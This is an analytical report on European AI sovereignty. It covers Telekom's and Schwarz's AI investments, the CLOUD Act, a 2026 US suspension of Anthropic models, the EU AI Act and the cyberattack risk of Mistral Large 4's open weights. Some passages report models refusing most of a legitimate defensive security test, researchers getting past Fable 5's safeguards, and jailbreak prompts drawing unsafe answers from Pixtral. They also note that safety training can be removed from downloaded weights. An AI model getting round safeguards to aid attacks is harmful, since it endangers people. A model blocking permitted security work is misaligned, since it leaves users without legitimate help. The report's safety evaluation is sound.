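A group of public hospitals that wanted AI to summarise doctors' letters could soon have offers from both T-Systems and Schwarz Digits. T-Systems might run a Mistral model in one of Telekom's data centres, and Schwarz Digits might run a Cohere model in STACKIT. Both could promise to keep the records in Germany, so the hospitals would have to compare how well the models handle German medical language, how easily each system connects to their patient records, and what it costs to leave the supplier later. Schwarz could also offer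 them Mistral Small 4, because its licence allows anyone to host it.

Schwarz has a head start in that it has already named its cloud and its AI developer as a package. Telekom has far more experience running IT systems for other companies, and T-Systems already holds part of the contract for the federal AI platform. That experience is probably worth more in a large public tender than an early announcement.

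### What can a larger stake buy?

If Schwarz's €500 million all went into ordinary shares at the post-money valuation, it would buy about 2.1% of Cohere, more than four times Telekom's percentage of Mistral. Schwarz's actual stake could be quite different, because it was a major shareholder in Aleph Alpha and may receive Cohere shares in the merger. It also called the money "structured financing", a broad term that can include loans convertible into shares or shares with special protections. Schwarz Digits did not give the terms.

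Larger investors can ask for more in return. As part of the Canadian government's investment, Cohere is making commitments to Canada. It plans to keep its headquarters in Canada and spend about $1.2 billion on computing infrastructure there by 2030. In September, Cohere (2026) had also reaffirmed that it would invest in both Canada and Germany. ASML's much larger stake in Mistral came with a technology agreement, but Telekom's has so far brought no public commitments.

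A large stake also has drawbacks. Schwarz would find it awkward to tell STACKIT's customers that another developer's model suits them better, and its cloud business could suffer if Cohere fell behind. Telekom can recommend OpenAI, Mistral or a free model for each job and lose very little on its shares. This freedom helps Telekom's customers but gives Mistral less reason to offer Telekom special prices or early access to its models.

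## How independent of the United States is Mistral?

If a German customer runs a Mistral model on its own computers or with a European host, no American company can switch it off. Mistral itself is less independent, because its data centres run on Nvidia chips, American investors own part of the company, and Microsoft agreed in July to pay for some of its computing capacity. A customer that uses Mistral's models through Microsoft's public cloud gives up most of the protection it probably chose Mistral for.

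Mistral defines sovereignty as control over data, models, computing capacity and production systems. A customer can control one of these without controlling the others. A hospital, for example, could keep all its patient records on site and still need an American company's chips to process them. The definition is most useful if the customer asks, for each element, who could read the data, cut off access or change the terms.

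### Who can demand the data?

The US Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018, after Microsoft had gone to court rather than hand over emails stored in Ireland. The Act lets American authorities order a provider of communication or cloud services to disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control", even if the data is stored abroad. A server in Frankfurt therefore offers little protection from such orders if an American company runs it.

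Under the Act, investigators need a legal order in a criminal case, normally a judge's warrant if they want the content of files or messages. American intelligence agencies work under other laws. EU data protection law restricts transfers to foreign authorities unless they go through an international agreement, so a provider may have to break EU law to obey the Act. In June 2025 Microsoft France's legal director, Anton Carniaux, told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to American authorities without France's consent, but said this had not happened so far.

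Such an order is much harder to enforce when a German company hosts the data. Microsoft doesn't control Telekom's servers, so it can't hand over records stored on them. American investigators would usually have to ask the German authorities for help, who would check the request under German law. German authorities can also demand the records for their own investigations.

However, an American court can claim jurisdiction over a foreign company that does enough business in the United States, as Telekom does through T-Mobile US. T-Mobile US presumably has no access to T-Systems' customer files in Munich, so an order to the subsidiary would not obtain them. But Telekom has much more to lose from defying an American court than a hosting firm that operates only in Germany does.

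Mistral also does business in the United States, so the same question arises when customers use its online service. Since August they have been able to choose whether Mistral processes their requests in Europe or America, according to Mistral's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026). Even if they choose Europe, Mistral may make "limited, safeguarded transfers" to subcontractors outside the region. A bank's lawyers would want to know what data Mistral transfers and to which companies.

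Most of Mistral's customers avoid this problem by running its models in their own data centres and cloud accounts. If a customer runs a model on its own hardware, Mistral never receives the data and so cannot disclose it.

### Could someone switch off the model?

In June 2026 Europeans lost access to two of the strongest American models for almost three weeks. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

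Anthropic had released the models only three days earlier. Amazon researchers had then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from China, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but if its tests were right, the government withdrew a product over something that users could already do with other models.

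On 26 June, the US government approved access to Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations, before anyone else. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that OpenAI was also asked to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

During the suspension, the EU negotiated with the White House about access to Anthropic's models, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was among those that lost access. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls on AI. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, wrote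 that the order confirmed some of Europe's worst fears.

The practical damage was probably small, because few companies can have built important systems on three-day-old models, and customers could go back to the older Claude models. An order covering every model from one supplier would be far more serious, and one against OpenAI would affect Telekom immediately.

A customer who had downloaded a Mistral model could have kept running it throughout under its original licence. Mistral can still change the terms for later versions, as it did between Large 3 and Large 4.

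A model without support slowly becomes less useful. If Mistral stopped supplying a hospital, its model would lack information about new drugs, though the hospital could connect it to a current database. Hospital staff could probably keep the surrounding software secure for some years, because much of it is open source. They would find it harder to correct faults in the model itself, and would not receive better successors. Mistral's closed products offer less protection, because customers depend on Mistral for access, much as they depend on OpenAI for ChatGPT.

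### What if the United States restricted chips?

Mistral's data centres and Telekom's Munich AI factory both run on Nvidia chips, which are designed in the United States and fall under its export rules. Mistral could not easily switch supplier. AMD and Google, which make the best-known alternatives, are also American, and the US Commerce Department warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate its rules. The Sparxity chips planned for Munich still have no delivery date.

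US chip export rules have so far been aimed mainly at China. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a broader rule that would have divided countries into three groups. Germany, France and Sweden were in the most favoured group, but Poland and several other EU members would have faced limits on chip purchases. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, before companies had to comply. Mistral and Telekom would have fared fairly well under it, but it showed that Washington was prepared to ration chips even within the EU.

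That rule also covered some models trained abroad on American chips, but only closed models that had taken more than 10^26 operations to train. Large 4 would have been exempt because Mistral published its weights, and training it probably took well under half that many operations. A future rule could be stricter, and Mistral plans to train bigger models.

If the United States stopped deliveries to Europe, chips already installed there would continue to work. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips contain no kill switches. But the data centres would gradually run short of spare parts and software updates. If 5% of the 13,800 chips that Mistral's bank loan covers failed each year and could not be replaced, about 11,800 would still work after three years, enough to serve many customers. Mistral's growth would suffer much sooner, because it plans to increase its computing capacity sixfold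 over the next year (Constantin, 2026, *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*) and needs new chips to do so.

Such a ban would also hurt the United States, because Nvidia would lose sales and Europe could retaliate. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes Nvidia's chips with machines from the Dutch company ASML. A complete ban on chip exports to Germany or France therefore seems unlikely, but delays or conditions on large orders seem more plausible.

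DGAP (2025), a German foreign policy institute, argued that the technological base would remain firmly under American control even if Europeans developed their own models, because running them requires immense computing power and specialised cloud infrastructure. Mistral has since addressed part of this objection by building data centres. In August it introduced European Compute Units, contracts that commit companies to buying capacity in its data centres for several years so that Mistral can build more. These contracts give European customers a claim on scarce chips, but Mistral still has to buy the chips from Nvidia.

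### Germany's debate about export controls

In autumn 2026, after the cut-off in June, the German debate was mostly about access to American models. On 2 November, in connection with the Digital Summit, Arthur Mensch warned that European companies could lose access to the best American models if governments came to treat AI as a weapon of war (Löw, *Mistral-Chef*, 2026). *KI als Kriegswaffe?* (dpa-AFX, 2026) extends the warning to Chinese models. Mensch wants Europe to develop its own models.

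German politicians and business groups had already raised similar concerns. In June Ralf Wintergerst, president of the digital industry association Bitkom, said digital sovereignty and AI skills should be among the top political priorities (Rundschau Online, *USA blockieren Top-KI*). In September the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, warned that Germany was becoming more dependent on American AI companies (*Minister fürchtet wachsende Abhängigkeit von außereuropäischer KI*, 2026).

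Mensch's warning also serves Mistral's interests. If the United States restricted exports of its best models, European companies would have fewer alternatives to Mistral. Restrictions on chips would hurt Mistral, which needs chips to train its next model. The June order makes controls on models a realistic danger, but it targeted two new models and lasted less than three weeks. It is weak evidence that Washington would permanently cut European companies off from American AI.

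### Can a customer take its software elsewhere?

The fourth element of Mistral's definition, production systems, covers the agents, database connections and access rights that a company builds around a model. Mistral's Studio can run in a customer's own data centre, so the customer does not need an American cloud provider to run it.

A customer can also become dependent on a European supplier. Suppose an insurer spends two years building 80 workflows in Studio, and Mistral then doubles its prices. The insurer can keep using the open-weight model, but it may have to rebuild some of the workflows in other software. It can limit this risk by keeping its own copies of the instructions, test cases and training data, and by checking before signing that it can export the workflows.

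### Do American investors control Mistral?

Many of Mistral's investors are American. According to TNW, the existing shareholders that took part in the Series D include the venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz, Lightspeed and General Catalyst, as well as Nvidia and Salesforce Ventures. PSG Equity is also American, and so are Advent and BlackRock, whose funds invested for the first time. Microsoft is another shareholder. Mistral has not published how much each owns.

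A shareholder has no right to the data of a company's customers, even if it has votes or board seats. An American court could order BlackRock to hand over its own documents about Mistral, but BlackRock couldn't obtain a German hospital's records from Mistral.

If an American company bought Mistral outright, rather than a minority stake, a court could treat the French subsidiary's data as under the parent's control, and the CLOUD Act would probably apply. The French government could block the purchase, because investors from outside the EU need its approval to take control of a French company in a sensitive field such as AI, or to acquire more than 25% of the votes in an unlisted one.

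American investors can influence Mistral without controlling it. They may press for a listing in New York or more business in the United States, and Mistral will need some of them again in its next funding round. Nvidia has more influence than the others because Mistral uses its chips, and this would hardly change if Nvidia sold its shares.

### What did Mistral and Microsoft agree in July?

On 21 July 2026 Microsoft and Mistral (2026) announced a "multibillion-dollar agreement" to expand AI infrastructure in Europe. They did not disclose the exact sum or duration. Dastin reports in *Microsoft to fund Mistral's European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal* that, in a joint interview, Mensch declined to provide details and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the deal did not include a new stake in Mistral.

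Mistral will supply computing capacity using thousands of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips, and Microsoft will pay to use part of it. Microsoft can use this capacity to develop AI and run its own cloud and AI services, according to the joint statement quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Bets Big on AI, Signs Multi-Billion-Dollar Pact With Mistral* (2026). Microsoft's cloud customers will also be able to develop software in Mistral's French data centres.

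Mistral also supplies models to Microsoft. Medium 3.5 and OCR 4, which extracts text from documents, are available in Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications. Medium 3.5 is also in Copilot Studio, which companies use to build their own assistants. Customers can run Mistral's open models on Azure Local, a version of Microsoft's cloud software that runs in a customer's own data centre and can work without an outside connection.

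Microsoft brings its sales network, security software and money for winning customers. It and Mistral are preparing a joint sales plan and will seek business together "across Europe and globally". They will pay for trial projects, run workshops and offer customers credits for Microsoft's cloud. These plans are far more specific than anything Telekom and Mistral have announced, and they target the same kinds of customers. Microsoft's sales staff could soon be offering Mistral's products to German manufacturers before Telekom's staff contact them.

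Microsoft will probably become one of Mistral's most important customers. "Multibillion" means at least $2 billion, or about 17 times what Telekom invested. If that were spread over five years, it would be $400 million a year, or 40% of the annual recurring revenue Mistral hoped to reach by December. Mistral could hardly ignore what a customer that size wants, though it would still own the data centres if Microsoft left.

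When Microsoft and Mistral announced their first partnership in February 2024, the European Commission said it would analyse the agreement, according to ITPro's *Microsoft’s Mistral AI partnership has EU regulators concerned*. In May 2024, Britain's competition authority concluded that the partnership did not give Microsoft material influence over Mistral. The new agreement is much larger, so that finding is not a reliable guide to it.

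Smith argued that combining American and European technology would give customers "continuous and assured access". Microsoft promised in 2025 to go to court against any government order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. That promise offers some protection, but a lawsuit takes time, and Anthropic had to switch off its models on the day it received the order. Microsoft might have to obey a similar order while it waited for a judge to rule.

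The companies' statements also don't make clear who will operate the services that Microsoft's customers use in Mistral's data centres. If Microsoft's staff or software controls access to the files, the CLOUD Act could apply even though a French company owns the building. If Mistral alone controls access, customers would be better protected.

The agreement weakens Mistral's claim to be an alternative to American suppliers, because Mistral will use some of its capacity to help the largest of them grow in Europe. In August, Mistral described European computing capacity as scarce and hard to secure. The money may still strengthen Mistral by paying for data centres it could not otherwise afford. The agreement changes little for customers who download the weights and run them without Microsoft.

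### A German hospital's three choices

A hospital in Hanover that wanted Mistral Large 4 to draft discharge letters from doctors' notes could run the model in Telekom's data centre, on Microsoft's public cloud or on its own machines.

| | Telekom's data centre | Microsoft's public cloud | Its own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could access the records? | the hospital and authorised Telekom staff | the hospital and, in some cases, Microsoft | the hospital |
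| Could a US court order obtain them? | possibly, but with difficulty | yes, through Microsoft | practically only with German help |
| Could a US order stop the service? | not quickly | yes | not quickly |
| Who keeps the system running? | Telekom | Microsoft and the hospital | the hospital |

Telekom's data centre would keep the records in Germany under a German company's control, and Telekom would maintain the hardware. The hospital would depend on Telekom's prices and reliability. Telekom would first need a licence from Mistral to offer Large 4. If the two companies' partnership failed, the hospital could take its documents and workflows to another licensed host or install the model itself.

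With Microsoft, the hospital could start quickly and buy a well-tested set of security tools. The companies named only Medium 3.5 and OCR 4 in July, so the hospital might have to choose one of those instead of Large 4, or rent computers from Microsoft and install Large 4 on them. It could encrypt stored records with a key that Microsoft doesn't have, but the model can't summarise encrypted text. The notes would have to be readable in the computer's memory during processing, unless the hospital used special hardware to protect them there too. Deleting the text right after processing would leave Microsoft with less to hand over.

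The hospital would be most independent if it ran the model on its own machines. If it disconnected them from the internet, neither Microsoft nor Telekom nor Mistral could see the notes or stop the service. It could also run the model on Azure Local, but then it would rely on Microsoft for software updates. Either way, it would need a server with at least four large Nvidia chips, which would probably cost a few hundred thousand euros, and staff to maintain it. Criminals regularly attack hospital computers, and a badly maintained server may put patient records at greater risk than an American warrant would.

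Most hospitals would probably do best with a German host, because few have the staff to run such a system well themselves. A large university hospital with its own computing centre could reasonably use its own machines. Microsoft's cloud makes sense for less sensitive work, such as translating the canteen menu or drafting job advertisements, especially if the hospital already uses it.

### Is partial independence worth paying for?

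Mensch thinks independence is very valuable, even though Europe can't be fully independent. In an essay published on 15 October, he argued that whoever owns a closed model decides its price, its permitted uses and which versions stay available. Europe already pays American cloud and software companies more than €260 billion a year, he wrote, and would become even more dependent if it stopped building advanced models. Jarek Kutylowski, chief executive of the German translation company DeepL, also wants Europe to have its own models, so that the profits from AI don't all go abroad. Both men sell European AI, but they are right that a model's owner sets the terms, and the June cut-off supports this.

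Others see more to gain from using AI than from building it. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission president, leans towards this view. Max Junestrand, who runs the Swedish legal software company Legora, thinks a competitive European developer of frontier models is unrealistic, according to *Mistral-Chef* (Cornelißen, 2026). He would rather European companies built applications on models they buy, as Legora does.

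The economist Cristina Caffarra, who campaigns for European technology through the EuroStack initiative, has accused American cloud companies of "sovereignty washing", or using the word "sovereignty" to sell services that remain under American control. Her criticism is aimed at companies like Microsoft rather than Mistral, but it now applies to some of the ways Mistral sells its models. Microsoft offers them as part of its "Sovereign Cloud", and Mistral (2026) listed the Microsoft agreement among its steps to expand "sovereign AI" when it announced a partnership with the Saudi company HUMAIN. TNW was undecided about whether Mistral's emphasis on control was "analysis or marketing".

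Neither Mistral nor Telekom could run its AI business without American chips, so "independent" is mainly a sales term when it describes a whole company. It can still describe a real difference between two services. A buyer can check who holds the data, who has the administrator passwords and what happens if a supplier withdraws. On those points, Mistral's Large 4 on a German server is clearly more independent than Claude or ChatGPT.

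How much that is worth depends on the damage an interruption would do. Suppose an AI service saves a company €10,000 a day, and there is a 10% chance each year that the company loses access for 19 days, about as long as the June cut-off. The expected loss is €19,000 a year, which would hardly justify replacing a much better American model for all the company's work. An interruption could do far more damage in a hospital ward or a power company's control room, and confidential data may justify a European service even if nobody cuts off the American one.

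Many companies could get much of the protection without giving up the best models. They could use an American model for ordinary work and keep a downloaded Mistral model for emergencies, testing it every few months on their own tasks. Mistral Small 4 would be cheap enough for this and runs on a single large chip. Companies would have to accept worse results during an interruption, but their most important work could continue.

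## What legal duties and security risks come with Mistral's open-weight model?

Under the EU AI Act, Mistral is responsible for its models, Telekom for the services it builds with them, and customers for how they use those services. Training Mistral Large 4 probably took more than 10^25 operations. Above that level, the Act presumes a model poses systemic risk and gives its developer extra duties. Mistral acknowledges that the model could help carry out real cyberattacks. Mistral can improve the safeguards in later versions, but it cannot take back copies that people have already downloaded.

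### Who is responsible for what?

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, and for AI systems, the products that companies make with them. Mistral provides a general-purpose model, so it has to keep technical documentation, tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do, follow a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. These duties apply to any developer that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Mistral's American and Chinese rivals therefore have them too.

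A company that sells an AI system under its own name is a provider, and an organisation that uses one in its work is a deployer. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) also lists importers and distributors.

| Company | Activity | Role under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | publishes Large 4 | provider of a general-purpose AI model |
| Telekom | sells Voice AI Notes | provider of an AI system |
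| Telekom | resells Mistral's finished software unchanged | distributor |
| Telekom | lets its staff use ChatGPT | deployer |
| Telekom's customer | uses a finished system at work | deployer |

If Telekom only rents out computers and the customer installs Large 4 itself, Telekom probably has none of these roles.

Customers can become providers under the AI Act without noticing. A planning office that buys a finished system from T-Systems under the T-Systems name is only a deployer, but it becomes the provider if it commissions the same system and puts it into service under its own name. The contract should settle who the provider is before the work begins. Data protection law applies whichever role a company has.

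The roles also determine who supervises a product. The European Commission's AI Office supervises the models. It is also solely responsible for AI systems when the same company or group makes both the model and the system, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). The AI Office therefore supervises Mistral's own chat assistant. National authorities supervise Voice AI Notes, because a stake of less than 0.5% is far too small to put Telekom and Mistral in the same group.

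### Which rules apply in December 2026?

The duties for new general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Large 4 came out in October 2026, so it had to comply from the start.

The AI Office can now demand documents and access to a model, order a developer to reduce risks and, in serious cases, have a model withdrawn, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The office can also fine a developer €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. It says it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", so a fine without warning is unlikely.

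The 3% limit only exceeds €15 million for companies with more than €500 million in revenue. Mistral's 2025 revenue was lower than that, so the most it could be fined this year is €15 million, or 0.5% of what it raised in September. The 3% limit also applies to breaches of the main rules for AI systems, and for Telekom it would be about €3.5 billion. Fines must be proportionate, so Telekom is very unlikely to pay anything like that, but its lawyers have good reason to be more cautious than Mistral's.

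Since August, chatbot providers have had to ensure that people are told they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must also mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. For systems on the market before August, providers had until 2 December to start marking output. Telekom launched Voice AI Notes in October, too late for this extension.

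In July the EU postponed the strictest rules, those for high-risk systems, through an amending law called the AI Omnibus. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates. Systems for uses such as hiring, education and critical infrastructure must comply from 2 December 2027, and those that are part of regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. A manufacturer that wanted to rank job applicants with a Mistral model would have about a year to prepare.

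The Omnibus also took machinery off the list of products that must meet the full high-risk rules, and separate rules for machines will follow. This helps the machine builders that Telekom and Mistral hope to win as customers, though those builders don't yet know what the new rules will require.

### Did Large 4 take more than 10^25 operations to train?

Mistral has not published a figure, but the number of chips and the length of training allow an estimate. Franzen reported about 4,000 Blackwell chips and roughly two months. Each chip can do about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so the calculation assumes that Mistral used 40% of this capacity:

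4,000 chips × 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second × 0.4 × 5.18 million seconds ≈ 2.1 × 10^25 operations

That is about twice the threshold. Other plausible assumptions change the result considerably.

| Assumptions | Estimated operations |
|---|---|
| 4,000 chips, 60 days, 40% of capacity | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| 3,800 chips, 60 days, 30% of capacity | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| 3,800 chips, 45 days, 25% of capacity | 0.9 × 10^25 |
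| 4,000 chips, 60 days, 40% of capacity, faster 8-bit arithmetic | 4.1 × 10^25 |

If Mistral ran 3,800 chips for 60 days, it would have stayed below the threshold only by using less than about 20% of their capacity. That would be poor utilization, but it is possible with a mixture-of-experts model because the chips have to exchange a lot of data.

The model's size gives a second estimate of its training compute. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, or about 294 billion operations per token for Large 4. At that rate, Mistral would have reached 10^25 operations after 34 trillion tokens. Alibaba reported using 36 trillion tokens for its Qwen3 models in 2025, while DeepSeek used about 15 trillion for V3 in 2024. The main estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 operations would require about 70 trillion tokens, which seems high.

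The later reinforcement learning also counts toward the total. If Mistral ran 3,800 chips at 20% of capacity for those three weeks, the training added about 0.3 × 10^25 operations. Large 4 is therefore probably above the threshold, but perhaps not by much.

### What would crossing the threshold change?

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission keeps a public list of models with systemic risk, but the extra duties apply whether or not a model is on it. The developer has to test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce any systemic risks it finds, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers it runs on from attackers. The other duties still make sense after the weights are made public, but protecting the weights from theft makes little sense by then.

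Mistral could ask the Commission for an exception. The Act is aimed at models that match or exceed the most advanced ones in ability, and Large 4 scored less than half as high as the leaders on the Intelligence Index. This argument is reasonable for the model as a whole but much weaker for cybersecurity, where Large 4 is close to the best open-weight models and Mistral itself has warned about attacks.

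The Act also exempts developers of open-source models from keeping technical documentation and informing the companies that build on the model, unless the model poses systemic risk. Large 4 probably wouldn't qualify even if it were below the systemic-risk threshold, because its licence requires model-as-a-service companies to get separate permission. The Commission's guidelines exclude licences that require a separate commercial licence for particular uses. The French news site Goodtech calls Large 4 open-weight but not open source because of this restriction. Mistral Small 4 is much smaller and uses the Apache 2.0 licence, so it probably qualifies.

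This helps Telekom in one respect, because if it builds a product on Large 4, it can insist on the information the Act entitles it to. With Small 4, it may have to rely on what Mistral chooses to publish.

Mistral has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary set of commitments from July 2025 that developers can use to show they comply with the AI Act. A week before the code came out, Arthur Mensch joined other European executives in asking the EU to delay the Act's main duties by two years. The AI Omnibus later gave them much of the delay they wanted for high-risk systems but did not change the deadlines for models.

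The code's safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Under it, developers must always assess four risks, including offensive cyber abilities, and should send the AI Office a report on a model by the time they release it. If Mistral treats Large 4 as a systemic-risk model, the AI Office should already have a detailed assessment of how useful the model is to attackers.

### Does customising the model make Telekom responsible for it?

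A company that modifies Mistral's Large 4 would almost certainly not become the provider of a new model. Under the Commission's guidelines, it becomes one if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For Large 4, that is about 7 × 10^24 operations, based on the main estimate of its training compute. A company that doesn't know the original figure can use a third of the systemic-risk threshold instead, about 3.3 × 10^24.

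If T-Systems trained Large 4 further on a billion tokens of an engineering firm's documents, very roughly two million pages, the training would take about 3 × 10^20 operations, less than a ten-thousandth of the lower limit. A server with eight Blackwell chips running at 40% of capacity would need about 13 years to reach that limit. T-Systems would still be responsible for any product it built with the modified model.

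The test is easy to apply but a poor measure of danger. A company can change how a model responds to harmful requests with a small amount of training, and under this test it would not become responsible for the model.

### How much could Large 4 help attackers?

According to Antipov's *Нейросеть для защиты, которую можно использовать для атак* (2026), Mistral said when it released the weights that it had seen signs Large 4 could help carry out real attacks. Mistral had monitored requests to the model and found that the model refused attempts to attack live targets. The company was still changing the safeguards meant to stop harmful use.

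Mistral says Large 4 refused 96.6% of malicious cyber requests drawn from three public safety tests, up from about 95% for the preview. In Mistral's chart, Kimi K3 refused 94%, GLM-5.3 87% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 51%. Large 4 would still answer about 34 of every 1,000 such requests, and an attacker can try more than once. Developers can also train their models on public tests, so a determined attacker may get further than the 96.6% figure suggests.

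Mistral gave outsiders about three weeks to test the model before publishing the weights. Franzen reported that the testers would include developers, cybersecurity leaders and government authorities, though Stanciuc noted that Mistral called them only governments and enterprises. Selected partners also received the preview's weights and a version with lighter moderation, according to Le Fil IA's *Mistral lance une préversion de son LLM frontière Mistral Large 4* (2026), an AI-written news summary.

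Three weeks is a short time to find dangerous abilities in a model of this size. Mistral was also still training the model, and its coding improved considerably during those weeks. Unless the testers received updated versions, they examined a noticeably weaker model than the one Mistral released.

### Why can't Mistral recall the weights?

The weights are files that anyone can download from Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, and the licence lets people pass them on. Mistral could delete the originals, and the AI Office could order it to, but neither could delete the copies on other people's computers. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice-president for science, presented this as protection against losing access, but criminals with copies would keep their access too.

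OpenAI can tighten the safeguards on a closed model for all its users at once, and can block any user it catches planning an attack. Mistral can do this only on its own online service. It can't see what people do with downloaded copies, so its finding that Large 4 refused attacks on live targets is weak evidence of how those copies behave. Anyone with the weights can also alter the model, including its safety training. If Mistral publishes a version with better guardrails, attackers can keep using the old one.

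The release may still have added little to the danger, because two Chinese open-weight models already scored higher than Large 4 on the same cybersecurity index. The security publication Lawfare argues that free open-weight models had already become extremely useful for organising cyberattacks. It cites an independent evaluation in which an earlier Kimi model did well on structured security tasks, though less well than leading closed models at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. But every developer can make the same argument about earlier models, and together these releases keep improving the tools attackers can use for free.

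### Do defenders need a model that refuses less?

According to Franzen, Mistral argues that security teams should not have to depend on a provider that may refuse legitimate work or change its rules. Finding a weakness in a program takes much the same skill whether the user wants to fix it or exploit it, and a closed model often can't tell which the user intends. The problem is real, since Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra refused most of one defensive test.

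There is also some evidence that Large 4 helps. LeMagIT's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Mistral Large 4* (2026) judged that Artificial Analysis' results supported Mistral's claims about cybersecurity, though they also showed weaknesses in programming. In an endorsement published by Mistral, the American consultancy Booz Allen said Large 4 found vulnerabilities in source code about as often as other leading models, at an attractive cost. Stanciuc reports that some customers already use the model to test their own applications for weaknesses.

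However, not all defenders need public weights for this. Mistral is preparing a more specialised security version that it will give only to vetted companies, which may use it only on their own systems or on systems whose owners have expressly agreed. Mistral evidently thinks some abilities are too risky to publish, and that it can serve many professional defenders without publishing them.

Orange Cyberdefense, the security subsidiary of Telekom's French competitor Orange, has early access to this version. It will start by using the model for security tests and audits, and will also try it for investigating attacks, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Mistral AI ouvre à Orange Cyberdefense l'accès anticipé à une version spécialisée* (2026). It plans to restrict access, log what the model does and leave critical actions to human experts. Telekom also sells security services, so it would be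 an obvious candidate for the same access.

Small companies and volunteer programmers rarely get through vetting, though they maintain a lot of widely used software. Mistral's case for public weights is strong for them and for organisations that can't send confidential code to anyone, but weaker for large security companies, which can get a restricted version.

### What have outside tests found?

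The harshest published assessment of Mistral's safeguards comes from Enkrypt AI (2025), a company that sells AI security products. In May 2025 it tested two older models from Mistral's Pixtral line, which read both images and text. It used prompts, some with images, designed to get around the models' safeguards, and human reviewers checked the answers. The models gave unsafe responses to 68% of the harmful prompts and were 18 to 40 times more likely than GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to produce dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

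Enkrypt AI benefits commercially when models look unsafe, and such ratios can sound worse than they are if the other models almost never fail. But 68% is a bad result, even for prompts designed to make models fail.

MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks, reports a much better result for a text model from November 2024 in *Mistral Large 24.11 with output moderation (Recipe)*. It tested the model in French on hazards including hate, defamation and indiscriminate weapons, and rated it "Very Good", the second-best of five grades, which means it gave less than half as many unsafe answers as a reference system. However, the test included a filter that checked the model's answers, so the rating doesn't apply to the weights alone.

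*Hannibal Mistral*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that Mistral's recent releases were better at refusing harmful requests than its earlier ones. The post used only 30 of the 313 prompts in StrongREJECT, one of the tests that Mistral also uses. A single answer therefore changes the result by more than three percentage points, so the finding only mildly supports Mistral's claim that its safeguards have improved.

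The MLCommons rating is the most relevant to Telekom, because Telekom could add a filter to any Mistral model it hosts. Mistral offers a small open-weight model that checks both requests and answers and runs on one modest graphics card. The operator writes the rules in ordinary language, so Telekom could allow a security company to analyse malicious software and block the same request from a school. Telekom could also log requests and suspend customers who misuse the service. A downloaded copy of a Mistral model has none of these protections unless its owner adds them.
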